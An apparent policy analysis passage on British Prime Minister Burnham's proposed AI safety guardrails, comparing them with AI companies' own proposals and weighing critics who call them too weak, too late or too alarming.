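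The companies gave Burnham more reason for hope. On the day he spoke to MPs, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the American government to have the power to halt the development of dangerous models, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei also wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use its latest model to train the next. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

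Large Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made an American safety law more likely, though Trump could still veto one. If Congress passed something close to Amodei's proposals, the compact would be much easier to achieve. Britain would then be asking Washington to coordinate rules that the United States already had, and other countries could copy them.

There is reason to suspect the companies' enthusiasm. Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier, and its share price rose more than 10 per cent on the day Amodei called for limits. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not think that the delay or the proposed rules would ruin the business.

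### Too weak, or too alarming

Burnham's proposals are modest compared with the companies'. His guardrails contain no waiting period, no limit on capability and no explicit power to halt development, although he called the combination of these dangers a tipping point. An agreement on reporting and independent checks would give governments better warning that AI was getting out of control, but they would still need the power to act.

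Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, thought Britain should not wait for the developers' consent. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he argued that the government should see what data goes into the models and consider "making transparency a condition of operating here". The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a related complaint about Narayan's October speech. Parliament could act on Harvey's idea without persuading anyone in Washington or Beijing. But training data is an odd place to start, because the institute's letter was about what models do inside the companies, and a list of training documents would reveal little about that.

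Others thought Burnham was late. According to The Week, the *Financial Times* said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd wrote that it had taken the DWP attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about it. The attack on Hugging Face and the institute's own incident had both happened in his first weeks in office. He deserves some credit for changing his mind on new evidence, though, as the figures for automated research had changed considerably since the summer.

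A sceptic could complain, conversely, that Burnham alarmed the public on the strength of company statistics and a highly uncertain forecast. The DWP attack was the weakest part of his case. If criminals used AI tools to break into a government computer, that would be serious, but it would be misuse by people and would give MPs almost no evidence about whether AI can escape human control. By presenting the two together, he made a speculative danger seem more immediate than the evidence justified. Still, uncertainty is a poor reason to reject proposals as inexpensive as incident reports and outside checks.

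The possible harm to growth is also easy to overstate. The second and third guardrails would apply to a handful of developers, most of them foreign, and would barely affect a British firm that uses AI to answer its post. The warning itself might do more damage, because a hospital manager who is nervous about AI is unlikely to buy more of it if the prime minister describes it as close to a dangerous tipping point.

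Ough thought growth could strengthen Britain's position in the negotiations. He suggested that the country build on open-weight models and greatly expand its data centres, which might narrow the gap with the United States and China. More computing power would give Britain something to offer, but the data centres would first need grid connections, and the Manchester summit was 12 months away.
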